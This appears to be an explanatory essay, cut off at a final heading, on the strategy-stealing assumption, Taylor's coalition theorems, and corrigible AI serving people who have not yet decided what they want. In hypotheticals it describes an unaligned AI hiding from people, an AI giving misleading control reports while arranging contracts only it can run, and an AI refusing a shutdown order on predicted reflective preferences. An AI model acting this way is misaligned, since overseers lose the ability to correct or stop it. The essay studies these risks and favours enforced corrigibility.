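# The strategy-stealing assumption and the protection of human deliberation

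## What is the strategy-stealing assumption?

The strategy-stealing assumption is a claim about competition over the long-run future between people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that pursue their own goals. Roughly, whatever such a system could do to gain lasting influence, people with the same resources and AI working for them could do too, even before they have decided what they want the influence for. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI that tries to do what people want, gave the assumption its name and usual wording in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

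Christiano starts from a simple case in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He asks whether humans can expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to go to things humans like.

It isn't obvious that humans with 99% of the resources can expect to end up with 99% of the influence when an AI holds the other 1%. The AI may have one simple goal (the stock example is filling the universe with paperclips) and can start pursuing it immediately. Humans disagree with each other, and most don't know what they would want done with distant galaxies. Still, there is a simple argument that they can. Suppose the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, the same as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should expect as large a share as the AI, and the 99 groups together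 should expect 99%. Christiano takes this argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it for a restricted class of games. The 99% is an expected value, so it could mean a certain 99% share or a 99% chance of getting everything.

The argument depends on humans being able to gain influence "as effectively as the AI does", and the strategy-stealing assumption is that they can. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that lets them capture a similar amount of flexible influence.

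"Similarly sized" refers more to resources and position than to headcount. The condition matters because some strategies only work at a given size. Christiano's example is favouring people who share your values when you choose whom to work with. Anyone can do this, but it works better the more such people there are. So a majority can use a minority's strategy, but the reverse is often not true.

An "analogous" strategy is one with the same moves and a different beneficiary. Suppose an unaligned AI makes a fortune to spend later on paperclips. An AI working for people can make a fortune in the same way, with the money going to them instead. Most ways of gathering resources seem to carry over like this, but some may not. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules, in which a clever manoeuvre favours one set of values. Someone with other values may have no matching manoeuvre, and perhaps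 the best they can do is join with others to set up a fairer parliament.

Influence is "flexible" if people can decide later how to use it. Money, land, computing hardware, technical knowledge and a secure position are all useful for many ends. A steel mill is flexible in this sense, but a warehouse of paperclips isn't. People who are still working out what they want need flexibility, while an AI with a fixed goal doesn't, because that goal already determines how it will use its resources. If every competitive strategy committed its users to a particular goal early on, people would have to choose between deciding too soon and falling behind.

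### Where the name comes from

The name comes from combinatorial game theory, the study of games such as chess and tic-tac-toe in which players take turns and nothing is hidden. John Nash used the original argument in the 1940s on the game of Hex. Two players alternately colour cells on a board of hexagons. Red tries to connect the top to the bottom, Blue tries to connect the left to the right, and exactly one of them will have succeeded once the board is full. Nash showed that the second player cannot have a winning strategy:

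1. Suppose, for contradiction, that the second player does have one. Call it S.
2. The first player colours any cell at all, then ignores that cell, pretends to be the second player and follows S.
3. If S ever calls for a cell the first player already holds, the first player colours some other free cell and carries on.
4. An extra cell of your own colour never hurts in Hex, so the first player wins.
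5. But the second player, by following S, was also sure to win. Both players can't win, so S does not exist.

Since Hex has no draws, the first player must have a winning strategy. The same reasoning applies to any symmetric game (one where both players have the same moves with the same results), provided an extra move is never a disadvantage. If the game allows draws, as tic-tac-toe does, the argument shows only that the second player can't force a win. The argument fails in chess because a player would sometimes rather pass than move.

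No player in this proof actually copies a strategy, because the second player's winning strategy is only assumed and turns out not to exist. The proof shows that the first player has a winning strategy, but not what it is. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, asked whether this gap between knowing that a strategy exists and knowing what it is comes only from how people write the proof. They illustrate how wide the gap can be by taking any two-player game without draws and letting the first player choose which side to play. The first player can now certainly win, because one of the two sides must have a winning strategy, but choosing the right side means solving the original game, which may be very hard.

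The paper's main result concerns two narrower families of games, one modelled on Hex and the other on Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar and whoever eats the poisoned square loses. In both families, finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and nobody knows a fast method for problems that hard. The result applies to each family as a whole, and individual games can still be easy. In one game the paper discusses, all first moves are equivalent by symmetry, so any of them wins.

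The analogy with game theory is loose. The rules of Hex make the game symmetric, so Nash's conclusion follows. The real world has many players who act at the same time and can destroy things as well as win them, and whether people and unaligned AI have equivalent moves is in question. The strategy-stealing assumption is called an assumption because it takes that symmetry as a premise.

The name has still misled people. Wei Dai, who commented extensively on Christiano's post, worried that an unaligned AI might have a long-term plan that the humans' AI could not observe or understand. Christiano answered that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure its rival had used to find the plan, and that he had never imagined it watching the rival and copying it. Dai thought "strategy matching" would be a better name for that. He also objected that the unaligned AI found its plan by searching for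 the best way to reach a particular goal, and an AI that serves undecided people has no such goal to search with. Christiano agreed that this was the central issue. He replied that the assumption is that good plans for having a long-term impact can be turned into plans for acquiring flexible influence.

This reply also partly addresses the concern that a strategy may exist without anyone finding it. If people's AI is as good at searching for strategies as the unaligned AI, it should be able to find whatever the unaligned AI can find, and plans that neither can find make no difference. But the reply depends on people's AI being that good at searching.

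### Aligned AI, deliberation and competition

So the assumption depends on people having AI that is aligned with them. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. An unaligned AI is trying to do something else. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys you apples because it believes you like them, when in fact you prefer oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to do what you wanted. An aligned AI would also try to find out what you want, weighing how much the decision matters against how annoying it would be to ask. Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise about what it means for an AI to "try" and, even more, about what it means for a person to "want" something.

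The assumption fails if people can build smart AI but not aligned AI. For example, if every smart AI ended up wanting paperclips, building a very smart AI would be an excellent strategy for someone who wants paperclips, but it wouldn't work for anyone else. Christiano thinks this is the most important way the assumption is likely to fail.

With aligned AI, people could separate competition from deliberation, which Christiano calls "decoupling." Competition is the struggle for money, power, attention and territory, and it includes wars and political campaigns. Deliberation is how people work out what they want, alone or together, by thinking, learning, talking and settling disagreements. At present the same people have to do both, and years of competing change them. If AI could compete for them, they could deliberate without rushing, as long as somebody kept the competition from interfering.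 Flexible influence connects the two activities, because AI gains it by competing and people use it to pursue what they decide they want.

### Several claims under one name

In the comments, Dai noticed that people, himself included, had used the name for different claims. One is the premise stated above, that an unaligned AI's strategies have counterparts that give people similar flexible influence. This could be true or false, and it doesn't address whether people would use the influence well.

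People also use the name for the research goal of making the premise true, for instance by building aligned AI that competes as well as unaligned AI. Dai pointed out that this goal is worth pursuing only if flexible influence would get people most of what they really want and the premise is not too hard to make true. Otherwise researchers should do something else, such as helping someone gain a large enough lead to stop unaligned AI from ever arising, or helping the world's governments coordinate to do so. Christiano said that he had meant the assumption as something to assume for the sake of argument, and that he would be happy to have a separate name for the research goal.

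A stronger claim is that if people gain their share of flexible influence, things will turn out acceptably. Christiano seemed to rely on this claim when he said he might, for example, use the assumption to argue that a certain AI design would lead to an OK outcome. Dai noted that this conclusion also requires the universe and human values to be such that holding influence is enough. It might not be enough, he suggested, because some decisions may have to be made early, as measured by how much computation a civilisation has done rather than by the date. A civilisation that raced for resources first and put off the thinking might find that it had missed its chance. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, doubted that computation in general does this kind of damage. He thought that only computation that bears on the decision counts, and that working out a better way to cool computer chips would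 be harmless.

Conflating these claims makes it easy to treat an argument for one as an argument for the other. For example, evidence that aligned AI can make money as fast as unaligned AI would support the premise, but it would not show whether people will do anything good with the money.

### What the assumption is for

The premise is appealing mostly because it makes the alignment problem easier. Without it, one might conclude that an AI must know human values exactly before the competition starts in order to compete successfully on people's behalf, since an unaligned AI knows its own goal exactly and pursues it with full force. Nobody can write human values down, so people would be in a very bad position.

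If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, an AI only has to compete well, stay on its users' side and leave them able to decide later what they want. An assistant who is wrong about which fruit you prefer can still guard your house and build up your savings while you decide. Christiano describes this as lowering the goalposts to AI that is compatible with strategy-stealing. He says the lower goalposts are an important part of why he thinks people can solve alignment at all.

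Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, objects to the higher standard on similar grounds. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* he says his early reading led him to think that solving alignment meant learning to build AI that people would happily give more or less arbitrary power. He now thinks that is the wrong standard to focus on.

Even this easier goal requires the AI to be about as good at gathering influence as a system that ignores what its users think, while leaving decisions to its users.

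### How true does it have to be?

Christiano thinks the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation that people can basically act as if it were, and then think about the risk from each possible failure. He admits that there is no clean argument for it, and most of his post lists eleven ways it could fail. He treats the assumption as a default, but adds that someone who found enough failures might eventually stop doing so.

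Many readers have been more skeptical. In a poll attached to the post, 23 people gave a probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation in this sense. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and only four people went above 50%. These are guesses from a few self-selected forum users, so they don't settle the question, but they do show that people who take the idea seriously disagree about it. In a later talk on whether good values can compete in the long run, Carlsmith treats failures of the assumption as a deep threat that would remain even after people had solved the technical side of alignment.

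Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who also commented on the post, had a different doubt. He accepted that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of the resources and weren't fighting among themselves would probably keep at least 99%. But he was puzzled about how the world would reach that state. He usually worries about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and in those he expects the unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources. He could see the 99-to-1 split arising if people had mostly solved alignment and someone still built an unaligned system, by accident or out of malice.

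## Why might a majority of resources be enough to keep a majority of the future?

The claim that humans with 99% of the resources can expect 99% of the influence comes from a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. The game in the theorem is simple enough that one can see exactly which features make the result true. The real world is much messier, but Christiano argues separately and informally that it resembles the game closely enough.

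### Taylor's game

In a unit-sum game, each of n players picks an action without seeing the others' choices. Those actions, together with an unknown fact about the environment, X, that nobody controls, determine each player's share of a fixed prize. Shares are never negative and always add up to one. Here the prize stands for influence over the long-run future.

The relevant games are also symmetric, meaning that shares depend on what players do and not on who they are. If two players swap actions, they swap shares, and everyone else's share stays the same.

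Players can form coalitions. A coalition's policy is a probability distribution over the joint actions of its members, so members can coordinate their random choices. Separate coalitions randomize independently. Taylor asks how large a share a coalition can expect, averaging over this randomness but not over X. She wants guarantees that hold whatever X is, because she was thinking about AI systems that have to gather resources without sensible starting probabilities for facts like X.

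### A majority can sometimes take nearly everything

Taylor's Theorem 1 shows that in some games a majority can leave the minority with almost nothing. For any number of players n and any ε > 0, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition with more than half the players can get an expected share of at least 1 − ε.

She proves this with such a game, in which n players each name a whole number from 1 to k. The players who named the most popular number split the prize equally, with ties going to the lower number. A majority coalition picks a number at random and all its members name it, so it is certain to be the most popular. An outsider has a 1/k chance of naming the same number, and one who does shares the prize with more than half the players and so gets at most 2/n. There are at most n/2 outsiders, so together they expect at most (1/k) × (2/n) × (n/2) = 1/k. The majority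 expects the rest, which approaches the whole prize as k grows.

With 100 players and numbers up to 1,000, for example, 51 players who stick together can expect more than 99.9% of the prize.

So no general strategy can guarantee a minority a decent share in every symmetric game. This is reassuring if the minority is an unaligned AI, but much less so if it is us.

### A large majority can keep its share

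Theorem 2 is the one behind the 99% argument. Take any whole number k greater than 1, and suppose a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game. Then, given the policies of everyone else, the coalition has a policy that gets it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever X is. The proof is short:

1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as one opposing group, and call its size m. It has at most 1/k of the players.
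2. The coalition is therefore at least k − 1 times as large as the opposing group, so it can form k − 1 groups of m members each. Any members left over can do whatever they like.
3. Each of these groups rolls its own dice and chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the opposing group.
4. There are now k groups of the same size with the same policy. By symmetry they all expect the same share, whatever X is.
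5. These k equal shares can't add up to more than one, so the opposing group expects at most 1/k. The coalition expects the rest, which is at least (k − 1)/k.

In the 99-to-1 case, k is 100. If there are 1,000 players, the AI controls ten and the humans control the other 990, which form 99 groups of ten. Each of the hundred groups expects a hundredth of the prize, so the humans expect 99% of it.

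The humans never had to find out what X is. Suppose X is whether solar or nuclear power will turn out cheaper. The AI bets on solar with 70% probability, and each human group does the same. If the AI chose those odds because it understands energy markets better than anyone else, the human groups benefit from its understanding without having it themselves.

Taylor also considers spying, which seems easier for a small group to do to a large one than the reverse, because a large group has more people who might leak. That is a problem for the majority in Theorem 1, which does well only because outsiders can't find out its number. Theorem 2 is less vulnerable because the majority needs shared dice only within groups the size of the minority, so it doesn't have to be any better coordinated than the minority.

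*Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) gives a related result for one player against an alliance of all the others in symmetric zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the others' loss. The lone player can at best secure an even result, and sometimes does worse if the allies can randomise together instead of separately. These games have an equilibrium in which every player uses the same randomised strategy and nobody gains by switching to another, so if the allies all play that strategy, the lone player can't come out ahead.

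So these allies need to know the game well enough to work out the equilibrium, including any facts like X that affect the payoffs, but they don't need to know what the lone player will do. In Taylor's theorem, by contrast, the majority knows its opponent's policy, so it doesn't need to know X.

### Why a majority can fall short of its share

Under Theorem 2, a coalition with half the players can secure half the prize, and one with two thirds can secure two thirds. But a coalition with 60% can only be sure of half, because it is too small to form two groups as large as the opposing 40%. One might suspect that a better proof would close this gap.

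A majority of resources would not be enough to keep a majority of the future. In the comments on Taylor's post, a reader pointed out that a majority can lose a symmetric zero-sum game, and that Taylor's bound is therefore the best possible. The reader had first suggested that the theorem is weaker than it seems, but soon withdrew this. The suggestion was that subtracting 1/n from every player's share makes the game zero-sum, so the theorem looks like the claim that a majority never loses a symmetric zero-sum game.

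A five-player game shows how a majority can get less than its proportional share. Each player picks red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the prize equally. If all five pick the same colour, they split it five ways. Three of the players form a team, whose proportional share would be 3/5. The other two form a pair, and one picks red while the other picks blue. The team can then get at most half the prize, by having two members pick one colour and the third pick the other. If all three pick the same colour, they get nothing.

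- If all three pick blue, there are four blues and one red. The red player belongs to the pair, so the pair takes the whole prize.
- If two pick blue and one picks red, there are three blues and two reds. One red player is from the team and the other is from the pair, so each side gets half.

Swapping the colours changes nothing. The three can get at most half, even if they see the pair's choices before making their own, and Theorem 2 guarantees them that half.

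The team can get its half by following Taylor's proof. Two of its members copy the pair, one picking red and the other blue. That makes two reds and two blues. The third member has to pick one of these colours, which makes it the more popular one, so the third member always gets nothing.

If the three team members divide their half equally, each gets 1/6 of the prize, but if two of them drop the third and keep the half for themselves, each gets 1/4. Theorem 2 is about what a coalition can get as a whole, and it assumes that the coalition stays together, which humanity may not do.

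The team of three is at a disadvantage because three is an odd number. With seven players, a team of four can form two red-and-blue pairs and guarantee itself at least 2/3 of the prize, which is more than its proportional share of 4/7.

The same trick works in larger games. Suppose there are as many colours as minority players, and each minority player picks a different colour. If the least popular colour has *a* players, one of them belongs to the minority, so the minority gets 1/*a* of the prize (the same is true if several colours tie). With 149 players and 50 colours, some colour must have two players or fewer, so a minority of 50 gets at least half of the prize, even though the majority has 99 of the 149 players, just under two thirds.

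For very lopsided splits, though, the loss is tiny. If the minority has 1.5% of the players, the majority can form 65 groups of the minority's size and be sure of 65/66, or about 98.48%, instead of 98.5%. So this isn't a serious problem for the 99-to-1 argument, though it would matter if aligned AI had only a narrow majority.

### From the game to the world

Christiano's argument for treating the long-run future as something like a prize of fixed size starts from the many people alive today, who have different preferences and different kinds of influence. Roughly, he thinks the long-term outcome depends on how much influence each preference has and on which outcomes are possible.

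He doesn't think people today can do much about which outcomes are possible, because that depends mostly on facts about distant stars. The obvious exception is that colonising space sooner would give us access to more resources. But he thinks this effect is small, because astronomical events happen over billions of years and our decisions shift the date of colonisation by only decades.

Christiano expects groups with different preferences to eventually reach efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes that can't be improved for one party without making them worse for another. If an outcome weren't efficient, all the parties could accept some change to it, and he expects them to find that change in the long run. Once they have, every remaining choice favours some preferences over others.

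We can make this more exact by measuring how satisfied each party is and giving each party a weight. As long as the parties can also agree to lotteries between outcomes, every efficient outcome is the best available one for some set of weights, so choosing among efficient outcomes means choosing the weights. Short of causing extinction, then, what we do now affects the long run mostly by changing how much weight each preference gets, which is much like dividing a prize of fixed size. Preferences get much of their weight from the resources behind them, so gathering resources is a large part of the contest.

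Christiano admits that groups may not reach efficient outcomes, since bargaining can fail. Wei Dai objected to this step. He thought it amounted to saying that coordination is easy, at least in the long run, when it could be hard, especially on a cosmic scale. He also cited Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard, but was himself unsure whether coordination would turn out to be easy or hard. I think the objection matters, because parties who can't coordinate may waste part of the prize fighting over it, and then the situation no longer resembles a unit-sum game.

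Taylor's theorems also support Christiano's point that a majority can copy a minority, but a minority often can't copy a majority. The groups in Theorem 2 can copy the minority because each is the same size as the minority. But a minority in the number-naming game can't copy the majority, because it has too few members to decide which number is most popular.

Christiano points out that a majority can also stop a minority from doing something bad, instead of copying its strategy. If people who don't want the universe turned into paperclips hold 99% of the world's resources, they could shut the paperclip maker down. They might then keep more than 99% of the future, so Theorem 2 would only be a lower limit.

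But to stop an AI, people have to know that it exists. An unaligned AI with 1% of the resources would have a strong reason to hide, and people who hadn't noticed it couldn't use the other 99% against it. People would also have to agree to act, and do so before the AI could cause serious damage.

### What the theorem needs

Taylor's proof of Theorem 2 relies on several conditions, and it's worth separating them because they can fail for different reasons:

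- Groups of the same size that do the same thing expect the same results.
- Nobody can destroy any of the prize or add to it.
- The majority knows the opposing group's policy.
- An action that works for one group works for another group in a different situation.
- The players are willing to do whatever gets them the largest share.

Taylor discusses the fourth condition. Everyone in the game has the same list of actions, but in the real world, what you should do to gain resources depends on facts about you, such as where you are. If an AI gets rich by charging ships to use its harbour, people who live in the mountains can't do the same. Taylor suggests thinking of an action as a way of turning one's situation into a plan for gathering resources. The AI's action might then be to find the scarcest thing it controls and charge for it, which the people in the mountains could do too. But she says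 it isn't obvious how to interpret someone else's policy this way so that one can copy it, and she leaves the problem open.

The third condition is hard to meet because competitors keep secrets. The essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the argument with hedge funds. Someone with a million-dollar fund accidentally gives $100,000 to a rival. To avoid falling behind, the owner splits the remaining $900,000 into nine funds the size of the rival's and has each one invest as the rival does. On average the nine funds should do as well as the rival, so the owner keeps 90% of the total.

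The owner might not be able to find out what the rival is doing, though. Or the owner might know that the rival trains a machine learning model on old market data, but have no engineers who could build one. According to the essay, these difficulties are related, because the missing engineers would matter much less if the owner had the rival's code and data. People can use an AI's strategy more easily when they understand it better, which is one reason to do interpretability research, the study of how AI systems arrive at what they do.

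Secrecy matters less if the aligned AI searches for its own plans, as Christiano imagines, but then it has to be as good at searching as its rival.

If the humans do even slightly worse than the AI, the gap can grow. Taylor's players divide the prize once, but real resources can be reinvested, and whoever grows fastest eventually has nearly everything, as the hedge fund essay notes. In its example, one firm triples its money every year while another doubles it. If the humans start with 99% of resources and double them every year, while the AI starts with 1% and triples its own, the AI overtakes them in the twelfth year. With the same starting shares, but growth of 10% a year for the humans and 11% for the AI, it takes about 508 years. How long a large majority lasts therefore depends heavily on how close the two growth rates are.

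### Where the conditions fail

In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of the eleven possible failures it lists into three classes, which correspond fairly closely to the conditions above.

One way strategy-stealing can fail is that some goals are easier to gain flexible influence for than others. It may be easier to build AI systems or institutions that pursue easily checked goals, and easier for groups to coordinate around simple ones. Goals that are easy to argue for have an advantage wherever human opinion matters. Some values also require keeping humans alive to decide how to spend the resources, while others don't. Because of such differences in goals, one group could pull ahead of another with equal resources and equally clever AI.

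Another class covers cases where the game isn't zero-sum or, in Taylor's terms, where the shares don't add up to a fixed total. Threats to destroy things are the obvious example, but Finnveden lists others. Some groups may actively want other groups to have less, and may be willing to shrink the total to get their way. Small groups also have less reason to contribute to public goods, which benefit even those who don't contribute. His example is avoiding actions that increase the probability of extinction.

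Suppose everyone benefits from a safety measure in proportion to what they own. A group with 1% of the world's resources gets only 1% of the benefit, so it gains from paying for the whole measure only if the total benefit is more than 100 times the cost. A united group with 99% should pay even if the total benefit is only slightly more than the cost. The small group can therefore let the large one pay and use the money it saves to grow faster.

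The humans could try to copy this by splitting into 99 groups that each refuse to pay. Each group would then keep pace with the AI, but nobody would pay for the safety measure. Copying a strategy can therefore preserve your fraction of the total while making the total smaller. The theorem doesn't cover this possibility because it assumes a unit-sum game, in which the total is fixed.

Finnveden's remaining class is about people caring about more than flexible long-term influence. They also want to stay alive, stay in touch with the rest of the world without going insane, and enjoy many other things unrelated to that influence. So the majority might have a policy that would keep its share of the future but decline to follow it, because that would mean giving up some of these things now. How much harder human values are to pursue than simpler goals is a large, separate question.

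This classification leaves out two items on Christiano's list, the drift of values between generations and some strange possibilities involving simulated civilisations. Taylor's problem about copying an action from one situation to another also doesn't clearly fit any of the three classes. The classification is still useful because it shows that solving one kind of problem can leave the others unsolved. For example, a treaty that reliably prevented all destruction wouldn't help people whose values are harder to build AI for.

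### How would aligned AI come to have the majority?

Even if all the conditions held, the theorem would help only people who already had a large majority. Taylor calls it good news for anyone who expects a large majority of powerful AI systems to be aligned. Rohin Shah was puzzled about whether to expect that. The route he could imagine to a 99-to-1 split, with unaligned systems as the exceptions, also requires many AI systems to develop side by side and improve gradually.

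One reason to doubt this picture is that the early systems may all turn out the same way. If developers use similar methods, a flaw that makes one system unaligned will probably show up in the others. That makes a 99-to-1 split less likely, and makes it more likely that nearly all the systems are aligned or nearly all are unaligned. The theorem is then less useful, because people hardly need it if nearly all the systems are aligned and it doesn't help them if nearly all are unaligned.

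The hedge fund essay starts instead from the claim that humanity has all the power today and can only lose it by giving some away. The essay compares this to putting money into a Ponzi scheme. People hand some decisions to an AI system that they expect to serve them, and when they ask for control back, they don't get it. If people make this mistake only occasionally, they keep most of their power, and the theorem applies to what they still have. But they could make it everywhere at once, for instance by giving most of their important decisions to copies of one system.

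People might hand their resources to an unaligned AI even if they knew how to build an aligned one. In reply to Dai, Christiano said he was particularly worried that they would do this because it seemed sensible at the time. The AI then wouldn't need a clever strategy for winning resources from humans.

This also makes it harder to say who has the 99%. People could legally own almost everything while AI systems ran their companies, managed their savings and guarded their property. If those systems were aligned, it would be fair to count the resources as people's. Otherwise, people would in effect be the minority in Taylor's game, and in some versions a minority ends up with almost nothing.

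## What must an AI do for people who do not yet know what they want?

An aligned AI could look after people's property, but it isn't obvious what that involves when the owners can't say what they want it for.

Suppose the Marin family owns a farm, a small shipping firm and some savings. The parents want to keep the farm, their daughter would rather sell everything and build hospitals, and their son wants to turn the land into a nature reserve. The grandchildren are too young to have a view. The family gives itself thirty years to decide and has an aligned AI manage everything in the meantime. A fortune of the same size is controlled by an unaligned AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as it can.

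When Christiano discussed his essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition* with readers, he said he had imagined people deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation (about thirty years), but that this might not be realistic.

### The job

The Marins' AI has five things to do:

1. It looks for plans that would help with many long-term goals. Doubling the family's savings helps with hospitals, a reserve or a farm, while converting the barns into hospital wards helps with only one of these.
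2. It follows those plans to gather resources, which include a good name with customers and banks.
3. It keeps the Marins in control. They have to be able to see what they own, overrule a decision and dismiss the AI.
4. It avoids costs the Marins would consider serious, even when accepting them would be profitable. It doesn't bribe the harbour master or dump waste in the river.
5. It waits for instructions. Once the family has made up its mind, the AI sells, builds or gives away whatever the decision requires.

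The family can lose control even if the property stays in their name. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said people may find it hard to take work back from AI because they may have nobody else who can do it comparably well, and because they may be unsure whether anything is going wrong. By year twenty, perhaps none of the Marins knows how to run a shipping firm. To leave them a real choice, the AI might have to train a grandchild or keep a second manager ready, which costs money that the paperclip AI can invest instead.

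We can't judge the Marins' AI by how well it serves their values, because nobody knows yet what those values are. In *Scalable AI control*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano relies on the fact that many different values share some subgoals, such as making money. He can therefore compare AI systems that serve different values by how well each pursues those subgoals. If the Marins end up with as much money, land and know-how as the paperclip AI, and really control these resources, their AI has done its job.

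### Planning without a final goal

Christiano replied to Dai that people's AI would run its own search instead of copying its rival. Dai then asked what the AI would be searching for.

Dai saw two possibilities. The AI might work out the best plan for making paperclips, as if that were its own goal, and then convert this into a plan for gaining flexible influence. Or it might look for flexible influence from the start. If the AI used the first method for the Marins, it would find that a good paperclip plan begins with buying an iron mine, then ask what a mine is worth to people who don't want paperclips. If it used the second, it would ask which purchases would leave the family well placed whatever they decide.

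Christiano meant the second. He thought the AI could use the same facts about gaining influence that the unaligned AI might discover, or other equally useful facts. He expected it to know something about its user and to look for a strategy good for that user. In the worst case, where it understood nothing about the user, it should still do no worse than an AI looking for what is useful for a variety of long-term goals.

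This limits how much the AI can lose by not knowing what the Marins want, but some loss remains because keeping options open can lower returns. The paperclip AI can tie up its money in a mine for forty years, while the Marins' AI needs assets it can sell when the family decides. Investments that are hard to sell often pay more for that reason. If the paperclip AI earned 6% a year and the Marins 5.5%, the family would have about 13% less after thirty years.

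Christiano had warned, as Dai pointed out, against an AI that first works out what its user values and then does whatever is best according to those values. Such an AI can accidentally stop being correctable, even though both steps look innocent. Suppose it reads the Marins' letters in year two and concludes that they value hospitals. If it then simply tries to build hospitals, it will treat the son's objections as an obstacle, whereas an AI trying to do what the family wants would treat them as evidence that it had guessed wrong. Christiano would rather the AI get into a good position to influence the world and ask the user later.

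### Corrigibility

An AI that does all this is corrigible in Christiano's sense. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he says he wants AI systems to help him find and correct mistakes he made in building them, stay informed, make better decisions and clarify his preferences. He also wants them to help him acquire resources, keep effective control of those resources, and make sure his AI systems continue to help in these ways.

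He thinks an AI could behave this way simply because it serves people's short-term preferences. Most people want a machine to turn off when they press the off button, so the AI turns off without needing any special incentive. It also doesn't need a very accurate model of the user, because it isn't hard to predict that people don't want their AI to lie to them.

Christiano also expects a corrigible AI's mistakes to shrink over time. Suppose the Marins' AI has a slightly wrong idea of what they want and has to build its replacement. If it simply pursued that idea, it would pass the error on. A corrigible AI would try to build a replacement that serves the Marins, and would take into account that they would prefer one that understands them better. So Christiano thinks developers only have to get close enough to the target, and later systems will then move closer to it. He admits the argument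 is "not at all formal", and it doesn't show that developers can train an AI that is close enough to begin with.

### What are short-term preferences-on-reflection?

In the 2019 discussion, Christiano said that corrigibility is about "short-term preferences-on-reflection". Several readers found this confusing, and Issa Rice, who posts as riceissa, listed six ways in which a preference could be "short" or "long". Christiano then answered for each of them:

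| What differs | Short | Long | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The time the preference is about | The near future | The distant future | Short |
| 2. What the AI evaluates | Its next action | The whole future, judged by some goal | Short |
| 3. How much the person has reflected | What they would say now | What they would say after much thought | Long, which is what "on reflection" means |
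| 4. How far the AI searches | A limited search | A search that finds surprising consequences | Neither, because this is about the AI's skill and not its aim |
| 5. How the AI holds its aim | "Whatever the user wants" | The particular things the user wants | Neither, because either could count as serving these preferences |
| 6. Whether people can follow the AI's reasons | They can understand them unaided | They can check them with help from other AI | Neither, though people with AI help may be a good way to find out what they would want on reflection |

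So for each step, the Marins' AI considers whether the family would want it to take that step now if they had thought it through. It doesn't try to work out the best use of the farm over the next thousand years.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, found the first row puzzling. People like the taste of sweets and avoid them only because of what happens later, so an AI that cared only about the near future would apparently serve them sweets. Christiano replied that he meant preferences about what happens soon, which people form partly by considering later consequences. Someone who turns down a sweet for the sake of their health has a short-term preference not to eat it. He said he was mostly thinking of things like control, knowledge and acquiring resources.

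Reflection matters because people can't always tell whether they are in control. The Marins' AI could send them a monthly report showing that they own everything, while arranging the firm's contracts so that only the AI could run the firm. The Marins would say they were in control, but they wouldn't say so if they understood the contracts. The AI would still meet a standard that depended only on their present opinion.

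Nobody has an exact definition of what a person would want on reflection. Christiano suggested that "actual preferences" might be a better name for this, and thought the best way to find out what these preferences are was to ask what the person would say after an idealised process of reflection. He accepted that any particular process could fail, for example by turning the person into someone selfish whose values are opposed to the ones they started with.

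Dai also complained that "short-term preferences" was vague enough for Christiano to mean narrow preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday, when he argued that the AI was safe, and much broader ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow preferences belonged to one step in iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed training method in which people work with AI assistants on problems they couldn't solve alone, developers train a new AI to do what the whole team does, and the new AI then joins the team. After many rounds, the AI that people finally use would have learned from an even smarter AI, which knew everything unaligned systems know about which resources are useful. He admitted that an older post of his had used "narrow" for what he now called "short-term".

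### Would it switch off?

The older idea of corrigibility comes from a paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. A corrigible AI must at least tolerate its creators' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the AI should tend to repair it or tell its creators. When the AI changes itself or builds new systems, it must preserve their ability to correct it.

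Dai saw that this could conflict with serving preferences-on-reflection. Suppose that in year twelve the son is furious about a lost contract and orders the AI to shut down. The AI predicts that after a week's thought he would want it to continue. An AI that is corrigible in the older sense would shut down anyway. An AI that serves his preferences-on-reflection might refuse, even if its prediction were wrong.

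Christiano answered that being corrigible is not the same as satisfying someone's short-term preferences-on-reflection. People normally want to be able to correct their AI, so an AI that serves their preferences will normally let them. Whether it does so in every case depends on what they would want on reflection. If a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people decided not to be corrigible, he would expect it to be right on average. But he also said we may want to enforce corrigibility in all cases as a safeguard, even when we wouldn't prefer it on reflection.

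Even if the AI is usually a better judge than an angry son, there is good reason to prefer the safeguard, because one kind of error is much worse than the other. If the AI shuts down when it shouldn't, the Marins may lose a few weeks' profit before they switch it back on, but if it refuses to shut down when it should, they may lose the ability to switch it off at all.

Dai also noticed that the distinction weakens one of Christiano's arguments for optimism. An AI that learns corrigibility easily might still fail if it also has to learn how people would reflect, and to start from the right person's state of mind. It could correctly learn that the Marins now want to be able to switch it off, but wrongly conclude that they wouldn't want this after reflection. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, which nobody can define clearly, and thought his approach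 was most likely to fail on this point.

### Can an AI obey and still compete?

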